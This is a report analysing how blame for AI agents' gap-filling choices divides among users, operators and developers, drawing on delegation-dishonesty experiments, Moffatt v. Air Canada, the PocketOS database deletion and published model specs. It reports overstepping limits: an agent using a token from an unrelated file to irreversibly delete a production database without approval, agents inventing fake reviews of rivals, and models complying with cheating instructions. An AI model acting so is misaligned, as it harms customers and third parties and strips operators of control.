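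The owner might reply that delegating a task passes on responsibility for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines good delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, but it also requires clear boundaries and clarity of intent, which the owner's one-line instruction lacked. It is also unclear who would receive the responsibility. A human assistant who invented the complaints would deserve much of the blame for them. If an AI agent cannot deserve blame, the human assistant's share does not automatically pass to the owner, because blame is not a fixed amount that someone must bear. The owner deserves blame only for their own conduct, and how much depends on what they knew and why they said so little.

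### Three owners with the same instruction

Imagine three restaurant owners who type the same sentence, with the same result.

The uninformed owner bought the agent to reply to reviews and has used it only for that for the past year. Last night, without telling anyone, the booking company gave it the ability to post reviews on any site. This owner expected politer replies to customers and had no reason to mention rivals. They are not to blame for the harm, though they would be if they learned about the complaints and left them online.

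Real users may often be in this position. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the reported failures into 23 kinds. Of 6,623 failures, 7.5% involved work outside the intended scope of the task, and 4.2% involved consequential or hard-to-reverse steps that the agent took without asking. When 73 experienced users read descriptions of these failures, they tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and the study asked for their opinions without testing whether they could notice the failures. Still, if experienced users think serious failures are harder to notice, a restaurant owner can reasonably claim to have missed one.

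Experience weakens that claim. Participants who had met a failure before rated it as easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible. But people do not always remember their experience when they need it. When the researchers asked participants to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific, relevant failure. Their recollections covered 14 of the 23 kinds, although each kind had happened to at least one of them. "You should have known" is therefore a harsher judgment than it sounds if it means only that the user had once seen something similar.

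The careless owner knows that the agent can post anywhere under any name, but never considers how it will raise the ratings. Fake reviews are a familiar form of cheating, so a minute's thought would have revealed the danger. Most people would call this negligent and blame the owner, though less than they would blame someone who wanted to harm the rival.

Some philosophers think even that is too much. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance resulted from an earlier act they knew was wrong. The careless owner may never have knowingly done anything wrong, since the question did not occur to them. But Rosen's condition would also excuse a parent who forgets to collect a child from school because of a football match, and few people would accept that. Forgetting something can show how little a person cares about it. The careless owner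 is at fault, though only modestly, for thinking about their own ranking and not about anyone the agent might hurt to improve it.

Giving vague instructions is worse when it becomes a habit. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that evidence of agents running under negligent policies might shift the balance of blame after an incident. An owner who has given agents one-line instructions every day for months, without ever checking what they did, has had many chances to consider the risk.

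The evasive owner suspects that the agent will cheat without being told to, and hopes that it does. They keep the instruction short so that they never have to type "post fake complaints about the place across the street", which they would be ashamed to do.

Courts call a similar tactic wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the manufacturer as if it had known about the competitor's patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

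The comparison is close but inexact. The manufacturer avoided learning about a patent that already existed, whereas the agent had not yet chosen anything when the owner typed the instruction, so the owner had nothing to discover but could have forbidden dishonesty. That makes the evasive owner look worse than many wilfully blind people. A courier who refuses to look inside a suspicious package might be delighted to learn that it contained books, but the evasive owner would be disappointed to learn that the agent had been honest and the restaurant was still in ninth place.

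Legal philosophers disagree about whether wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge. Alexander Sarch has argued that it is in some cases but not in all. The evasive owner seems to be one of the clearer cases, because they stay vague to benefit from a wrong while keeping an excuse for it. They deserve nearly as much blame as someone who ordered the fake complaints. They deserve slightly less because their instruction left the agent free to succeed honestly.

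All three owners typed the same words, so the instruction alone cannot show which of them deserves blame, though other evidence sometimes can. An owner who specified the font for the agent's replies but said nothing about honesty is harder to believe than one who is brief about everything. What the owner did after the rival complained also matters.

### How vagueness affects honesty

Experiments can test whether people behave like the evasive owner. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the largest such project. It used a die-roll task, a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported truthfully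 and 60 cents if reported as all sixes.

The researchers examined four ways of instructing a machine: rules, examples, a goal and ordinary language. In the first study, they randomly assigned 597 participants either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting through rules, examples or a goal. The second study, with 801 participants, used the same methods but let people in the delegation groups report for themselves if they preferred. About half did, and the main results for those groups cover only the people who chose to delegate.

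| Method | What the participant did | People analysed (study 1 / study 2) | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Reported each roll | 152 / 205 | about 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | 142 / 104 | about 75% |
| Examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of reports to train the machine | 150 / 103 | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 / 99 | about 15% |

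People who gave the machine rules had to write down the lie if they wanted to cheat, for instance by telling it to report a six whenever the die showed a two. People who used the dial only had to express an interest in profit. Köbis and colleagues had predicted more cheating with examples and goals because these let people deny, even to themselves, that they had asked for it.

The 15% figure is less certain than the main findings because it depends partly on how the researchers counted. They counted people as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy, so someone who stopped one step short was a partial cheat. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the maximum. The main findings held when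 the researchers compared the sizes of the reported rolls and when they changed the labels on the dial.

The drop from 95% to 75% is more puzzling, and the researchers had not expected it. People who wrote rules had to be as explicit about lying as people who lied in person, yet more of them lied. Having a machine deliver the lie apparently makes cheating easier even when the instruction is clear. Deniability may explain much of the further drop below 75%, but the evidence for this is indirect. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

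Ordinary language, which is how most people instruct AI agents, produced much less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with rules, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Either the readers were too suspicious or some writers had hinted at cheating without admitting it. In a fourth study, people gave instructions for declaring income subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare slightly less of it than they asked humans to, 82.9% against 85.0%.

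The first study assigned people at random, so it is good evidence that how they gave instructions changed what they asked for. Many people who would have reported honestly in person were willing to set a machine to cheat, which makes the evasive owner a realistic figure. But the experiment cannot show which participants were evasive and which were careless. Some may have turned the dial towards profit without considering that the machine could earn more only by lying.

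Köbis and colleagues also did not measure how much blame anyone deserved. The stakes were a few cents, and cheating in the die-roll task took money only from the research budget. Cheating with the dial was not acceptable just because most people did it. But the fact that most people did it makes the dial's designer seem more blameworthy, since a different design would have tempted fewer people.

The researchers also gave the most dishonest instructions to four language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the human results are of more lasting interest. Only about four in ten people obeyed instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Someone who hints at wrongdoing to a human assistant risks a refusal or an awkward request to explain exactly what they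 mean.

Delegating to a machine can make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they collectively contribute enough. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as considerate towards a partner who had chosen to give a decision to a language model as towards one whose decision had been given to the model at random, and they generally thought it appropriate to delegate openly. Using an agent is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith, but it is suspicious when the user gives a vague instruction and would profit if the agent misread it.

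### Delegating the blame to another person

People used assistants to avoid unpleasant choices long before they had AI agents. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Participants didn't need to ask agents to be stingy, because they could hire the ones who gave the least.

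Users of AI can do something similar. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Someone who picks a system because its defaults are ruthless has already shown much of what they want before typing an instruction.

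In *Shifting the Blame*, the economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating also protects people from punishment. One player in a group of four could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone five, or unequally, giving nine each to themselves and a second player and one each to two recipients. They could also let the second player decide. One of the recipients could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the other players.

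Players who chose the unequal split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. Players who delegated lost only 1.31 points if the second player then chose the unequal split, while the second player lost 3.96. Avoiding punishment was also a motive for delegating. Only 17% of players delegated when punishment was impossible, compared with 56% when it was possible. When people played ten rounds, the recipients never learned to punish delegators more, and delegation became more common.

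Another version of the experiment suggests that the possibility of a fair result only partly explains why recipients were lenient towards players who delegated. In this version, players could delegate to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unequal split, the same as the proportion of second players who had chosen it. If the die chose the unequal split, the person who had used it lost 2.98 points, more than twice as much as after delegating to a person. The risk to the recipients was the same, so the difference seems to come from having another human to blame.

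Like the second player, an AI agent chooses for reasons of a sort, but as with the die, taking points away from it would mean nothing. If the agent does not deserve blame, an evasive user should not get the large reduction in punishment that players received for delegating to a person. The user may not deserve even the smaller reduction for using the die, since a user can tell an agent to be honest but nobody can influence a fair die.

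### Moral crumple zones

People can also easily blame users too much. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when, as the nearest human, they take the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology and those behind it.

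One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and workers in the control room had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so the workers had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging.

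The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, faced an even worse design. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot wrongly raised the nose. The plane's angle to the oncoming air became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

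Elish did not claim that the people at the controls were faultless. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down, and police suspected that she had been streaming a television programme. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and that the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car did not work while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her inattention was a fault, but it does not account for the other failures.

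A moral crumple zone does not form after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered none. The technicians' only sign of a problem was patients' complaints of pain. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects misplaced blame mainly soon after a well-publicised accident, and where the operators had some sign of trouble but too little information or authority to deal with it.

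Some users of AI agents are in that situation. Suppose the restaurant owner tells a waiter to approve the agent's posts, which arrive at 200 an hour, and the waiter approves a fake complaint without reading it properly. The waiter looks responsible for having clicked "approve", but the owner and the booking company created a job that nobody could do well. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also points out that people often assume an agent's owner is responsible, but the agents themselves do not reliably behave as though they answer to that owner.

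Elish's objection is weaker when users are blamed for the instruction itself. Pilots have seconds to respond to an alarm, while users can usually take as long as they like to write an instruction. The objection is weaker still when users give up control on purpose, as the person running MJ Rathbun did by telling the agent not to ask, because they cannot then complain that they lacked control.

The objection fully excuses the uninformed owner and partly excuses the careless one, who still deserves blame for failing to consider how the agent might raise the ratings. But the careless owner did not build an agent that could post under false names, or decide that it should do so without showing anyone a draft. If they are blamed for those decisions too, they become a crumple zone, shielding the booking company from blame.

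## The case for blaming the operator who deployed the system

In the restaurant example, the booking company decided what the agent could do without anyone's approval.

### Deciding how much a bad guess can cost

Two restaurant booking companies might use the same model, with the first letting its agent publish reviews and the second only letting it write drafts for the restaurant to post. A careless restaurant owner using each service asks the agent to get the restaurant to the top of the local ratings, and both agents invent complaints about a rival. The first agent publishes them and the rival loses customers. The second agent's drafts go to the owner, who deletes them. Both agents made the same bad guess, but the first did more harm because its operator had allowed it to publish.

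Operators decide which tools a system has, which accounts and files it can reach, and when it must stop for approval. They also write its background instructions, which affect how much it has to decide for itself. In this case, a line telling the agent never to write about other businesses would have settled the question. Operators make these decisions in advance, knowing that users write short instructions and that the system will sometimes guess badly. They cannot know which guess will go wrong, but they usually meet the knowledge condition if foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. Because they set the system's permissions, they can also limit how bad the harm gets.

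An operator also sees more of the system's behavior than any one user does. A restaurant owner might come across one strange post in a year, but a company that serves thousands of restaurants hears about all of them.

An agent also needs permissions to be useful, so an operator is at fault for granting them only when they give the system more power than the work needs, or more than the operator has reason to trust it with. Granting a permission that later made a harm possible is not enough, just as an employer is not at fault merely for giving a driver a van.

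### A proposal to centre accountability on deployers

Much writing on AI governance focuses on developers. Chen (2026), in *Operational Responsibility in AI Governance*, argues that primary accountability should instead rest on decisions about deployment, though developers would keep some obligations. Chen calls this approach "user-centric", but it places primary accountability on whoever puts the AI to work, usually the operator in this report's terms.

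Chen argues that clear lines of responsibility would help the public trust AI and keep people answerable for decisions they make with its help. Chen expects that making users bear the consequences of how they use AI would counter imbalances of power. Chen also draws on legal principles about instruments, which hold responsible the person who uses a thing rather than the person who made it.

The first two reasons support naming a responsible party in advance, but they don't show that this party deserves blame. If a school made its head teacher answerable for every playground accident, people would still have to ask whether the head teacher had done anything wrong. The point about power fits a large employer that uses AI to screen job applicants much better than it fits a small business that rents a model from one of the world's richest companies.

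The claim about instruments does concern whether the operator deserves blame, because people who choose to use a thing are normally responsible for what they do with it. But Andreas Matthias challenged this principle in his argument about learning machines.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights and applied for the discount within a week, but the airline refused.

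In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there.

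Rivers found Air Canada itself negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another, and should not have to check them against each other.

The operator is easy to blame in this case, partly because the chatbot probably was not filling a gap in its instructions. Air Canada already had a policy on late applications, and the chatbot misstated it. The airline never explained how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may only have been repeating an outdated script.

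The case would have been harder if Air Canada had never decided whether to accept late applications and the chatbot had invented a generous policy. Moffatt would have had just as much reason to rely on the answer. But the airline would have had no correct answer to check the chatbot against, so its fault would have been letting the chatbot answer questions that the airline had not settled.

Lawyers have been careful not to make too much of the ruling. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary named after the case, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley was more critical, calling it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially in a message to a mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Air Canada also argued its case badly, relying on contract terms that it never produced.

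### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate area for testing changes before customers see them.

*AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a trade-press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, describes how the agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens of this type allowed every operation, including irreversible ones. Railway's system carried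 out the deletion without a confirmation step.

The volume held both the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on and the backups. The most recent copy elsewhere was three months old. PocketOS fell back on that copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to a later summary in the AI Incident Database, Railway helped recover the data and improve the safeguards.

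When PocketOS asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The deletion is not in doubt, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong, and the news item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* recommends treating such details sceptically.

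The agent failed in several ways. The reported rule covered destructive commands, so deleting the volume without approval was disobedience. The rule did not cover what to do when a credential failed to match, or whether to use a token from an unrelated file, so the agent's decisions to fix the problem alone and use the token look like gap-filling choices. Its belief that the volume belonged only to staging was a factual error that it could have corrected by checking. The gap-filling choices came first, and without the token the agent could not have broken the rule in this way.

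In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane (2026) mainly blamed his suppliers, Cursor and Railway, attributing the loss to "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". Cursor had advertised "Destructive Guardrails", which did not stop the agent. Railway had designed the tokens, allowed deletion without confirmation and stored backups beside the original data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said publicly that such a deletion should not have been possible. Anthropic trained the model that kept going, guessed and ignored the rule, but had no reported part in setting up PocketOS's files or Railway's tokens.

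Crane had a point, because PocketOS had not realised that a token for managing domains could delete data, and it had some reason to trust the protections that Cursor advertised. But a software company should find out what a credential can do before leaving it where an agent can read it, and should keep a recent backup in a separate place. Both precautions were good practice long before anyone used coding agents, so PocketOS was careless, though less so than the headline facts suggest.

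### More than one operator

Both Cursor and PocketOS fit the definition of an operator. Cursor configured the model, gave it tools and sold the result as a coding agent. PocketOS ran that agent among its own files and credentials, and someone there was also the user who set the task. It is also uncertain who wrote the safety rules. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, attributes them to PocketOS, but according to the incident report they were in the agent's system prompt, background text that a product's maker often writes at least partly.

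Railway did not operate the agent, but the way it designed its tokens determined how much damage the agent could do. The argument for blaming operators assumes that they are the ones with that control.

Brinsa describes a case in which an employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the company that built the application has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent then emails private information to the customer. The employee wanted only a draft, the employer may have assumed that someone would review it, and the application's maker may not have known that the records were sensitive.

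Chen's proposal needs another rule for such cases because "the deployer" could refer to several parties. A sensible rule would hold each party responsible for the permissions it chose, given what it knew or should have known about the others. PocketOS would be responsible for leaving the token where the agent could use it, Cursor for which approvals its agent required, and Railway for tokens that could do far more than their owners expected.

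The car rental businesses could still demand an explanation from PocketOS first, because they had bought its service and had no say in its choice of suppliers, just as Moffatt had no say in Air Canada's choice of chatbot. A company can owe its customers an explanation for the whole failure even if it deserves blame for only part of it.

Brinsa is too hard on PocketOS in writing that the agent never exceeded the access it had been handed. A cleaner who finds the key to a safe in a desk drawer has access to the safe, but nobody handed it over. Employers can leave keys in drawers because most cleaners know not to use them. PocketOS could not safely expect the same of its agent, so an operator has to assume the system might use anything it can reach.

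### Tools that do what nobody told them to do

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. According to Brinsa, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, quotes him arguing that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

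PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applies Ferguson's remarks to any business that gives software the power to act. But his argument is about software that follows instructions, so it does not cover choices an agent makes without them. The AI Incident Database quotes Crane as writing that the PocketOS agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". If that is right, the comparison with an obedient tool doesn't apply.

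Ferguson's conclusion can hold without that comparison. Brinsa points out that somebody selected the model, connected it to tools, issued its credentials and decided whether to record its actions. Even when the software chose how to act, it had not given itself the power to do so. This is a better reason to hold operators responsible, and it applies whether or not anyone gave an order.

The remarks expressed an enforcement official's attitude, with no new rule or court decision behind them. Ferguson's record also suggests a narrower view than his language did. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Brinsa reports Ferguson's position that the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the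 law. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

By a similar standard, the booking company's blame would depend heavily on what it had learned. If other restaurants had reported invented complaints, the company would have had reason to know. Its position is also worse than Rytr's in one respect, because its agent posted fake reviews unprompted, while Rytr's customers had to ask for a review.

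### Employers and their employees' judgment

Employment is a closer comparison than tools because employers hire people partly to use their judgment. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, employers in many legal systems must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of employment, even if the employer was careful. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* puts employees within that scope when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control, but not when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve the employer at all. A delivery driver who hits a cyclist while taking an ill-chosen short cut is within the scope of the job, but one who borrows the van for a weekend at the coast is probably outside it.

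An act can fall within the scope of an employee's job even if the employer has forbidden it. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway and caused an accident, and the company was liable because he was still doing his job, though in a way it had prohibited. The PocketOS agent also broke a rule while trying to finish its work, and a human employee who did the same would probably have been acting within the scope of the job.

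Two reasons to hold employers responsible for how employees fill gaps in their instructions are that employers profit from that judgment and that they choose whom to hire, how to train them and what to entrust them with. A US appeals court gave a third reason in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), after a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the dry dock that held it. Although the sailor wasn't serving any government purpose, the court held the government liable because damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of running a ship with a crew. This reasoning would also apply to operators of AI agents, since bad guesses are a characteristic risk of giving an agent open-ended work.

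The analogy fails because an AI system is not a legal person. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, so it does not apply if software cannot commit a legal wrong. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents, since the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a similar warning from Gabriel Weil, another law professor, that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave no one liable. Rivers avoided this difficulty by finding that Air Canada itself had been negligent, but that finding is not possible when the operator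 took proper care.

The *Restatement*'s limit on the scope of employment also stops working for AI agents. It depends on what the employee intended, and an AI agent, unlike an employee, has no private life or errands. Almost anything it does during a task would count as part of the job, including MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, and the operator would answer for all of it. The test from the dry dock case transfers better because it depends on the risks the activity carries, not on whose purposes the sailor was serving.

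Finally, an employee who might lose a job or face prosecution will often ask before deleting a database. Operators cannot count on such risks to deter an AI agent, so they should give it less freedom than they would give an equally skilled person.

Even where the analogy holds, it supports liability rather than blame.

### Models that operators cannot inspect

Operators can object that they did not make the model. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see its internal workings and can do little to change how it tends to behave. The company can write instructions, but the model may not follow them. If blame requires control over the harmful choice itself, operators rarely meet that requirement.

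Employers cannot be sure how their employees will behave either. A bank doesn't know which cashier will steal, so it counts the cash in the tills and requires two signatures for large transfers. PocketOS could have kept a powerful token out of the agent's reach without knowing how Anthropic had trained Claude. The AI Incident Database report recommends enforcing limits through permissions because a model may ignore limits that exist only in its instructions. If a token lacks permission to delete data, the agent cannot use it to do so, even if the model ignores a rule against deletion.

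Operators also know in advance that they cannot inspect the model, so they have reason to begin with low-stakes work, test the system on unclear requests and widen its permissions slowly. An operator that skips these steps cannot use its ignorance as a full excuse, because it chose to give broad powers to a system it knew it did not understand.

The objection is stronger when the harm comes from using a permission that the work needs. A chatbot must be able to write, so it can write something false or cruel. The booking company could have stopped its agent from posting on other restaurants' pages, but an agent that only answers the owner's customers could still insult one of them. Human review would help, except where the agent writes more than anyone can read. The operator then has to depend on the model's judgment, and can test it on only a small sample of what customers might say.

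Operators also depend on what developers tell them. A developer might replace the model after an operator has tested it, or fail to disclose a dangerous tendency it knows about. If an operator tested the earlier version, granted only the permissions the model needed and was not told about the change, the operator is in much the same position as the uninformed restaurant owner and is not to blame for the first harm that results.

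## The case for blaming the developer who shaped the defaults

Even a careful operator can run into a tendency that only the model's developer could have noticed. Suppose 1,000 restaurants ask agents from dozens of booking companies to get them to the top of the local ratings. All the agents use the same model, and 30 of them invent complaints about a rival. Each of those 30 owners sees one bizarre incident, and most of the booking companies see one or none. If the developer had tried the request 1,000 times before release, it would probably have seen the model cheat about 3% of the time.

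### Choosing a disposition

The developer chose the disposition that produced the 30 complaints, or let its training methods determine it, even though it chose none of the complaints individually. Similarly, a casino sets the odds and knows that some customers will lose heavily, even though it doesn't decide which spin will ruin a customer.

Developers cannot avoid this choice by declining to train a model on a subject. If a developer never trains its model on how to treat a user's competitors, the model will still treat them in some way, following habits it picked up from its training text or from training on other subjects. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, acknowledges that when Anthropic leaves a trait to be shaped by training data, this inaction is also a choice for which the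 company is responsible.

A developer who runs an agent thousands of times can easily measure a 3% failure rate that someone using it once could not detect, so the developer has less excuse for harms that recur. But repetition does not make each separate harm more blameworthy. A model that does damage in a thousand tasks out of a billion may cause harm less often than any human workforce, and its developer is at fault only if the developer could reasonably have done better.

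### Published rules for silent instructions

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers around the world have begun to publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them. These documents are useful evidence about blame because they show what a developer wanted its model to do where users and operators gave no instructions.

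OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, told its models to work out what the user intended. If that was unclear, they were to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state their assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. Models that act in the world were to be more cautious and minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. For example, a model asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them. A model asked to book a business trip should first confirm the budget it has assumed. A model advising someone about a difficult colleague should never message the colleague on its own initiative.

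OpenAI did not want its models to ask users to confirm every action. It warned that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving whatever they are shown.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026) comparing the new version with the previous one, quotes a passage on cases users did not fully anticipate. OpenAI writes there that a model that follows only the literal instruction fails people where they most need it, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. If the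 model expects that a user might regret a request on reflection, it can say so, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

The rule on controlling side effects has also changed from a root-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could override, to a default that users can explicitly switch off. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorise. It does make blame easier to divide when a user switches the default off, because that user takes on much of the responsibility for the side effects that follow. OpenAI's default still applies if the user says nothing.

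Anthropic relies more on judgment. Askell and colleagues prefer good values to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, though they concede that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, reading them neither too literally nor too liberally. If someone asks it to fix one bug, it should point out any others it notices, but not necessarily fix them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. During long tasks, where waiting for a reply can cause long delays, it should look for ways to keep working, but the moment before a destructive action is usually the best time to stop and check with a human. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what it is asked to do.

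Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database without stopping first, which was not how Anthropic had said it wanted the model to behave. The deletion counts against Anthropic's training but not its intentions.

Both companies also describe who is in charge of what. Askell and colleagues call Anthropic ultimately responsible for Claude, and add that operators who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's position: OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, "developers" direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. (OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds on its models, which this report calls an operator.) This divides authority but leaves open who deserves blame when something goes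 wrong. A company cannot reduce its own blame by writing that someone else is responsible.

### Alignment discretion

General principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" leave many cases undecided, and somebody has to decide them during training. Usually, annotators, who may be people or other AI models, choose the better of two possible responses, and the developer trains the model to produce more responses like the ones chosen. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the annotators' latitude in these choices "alignment discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

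They define three cases by scoring each principle separately. A principle scores 1 if it favours the first response, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither.

| Case | Scores | Example | What the annotator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle has a preference, and none disagree | "911" against "You should call the emergency telephone number" | Nothing, if the principles are to count |
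| Conflict | At least one principle scores 1 and another −1 | "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" refers the person to an expert | Which principle wins |
| Indifference | Every principle scores 0 | Two equally good answers that differ only in word order | Everything, with no guidance |

The first two examples are from Buyl and colleagues. Indifference usually concerns trivial matters like the one in the table, but it can also arise because nobody wrote a principle for something important. A list that covers honesty towards users but not the treatment of people outside the conversation might be indifferent between an agent that leaves a rival restaurant alone and one that pesters its staff.

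To see how often each case arises, the researchers took two public sets of human comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response each of 21 principles favoured. These came from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, which had used them as a starting point for consulting the public. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs and agreed or were indifferent in the rest.

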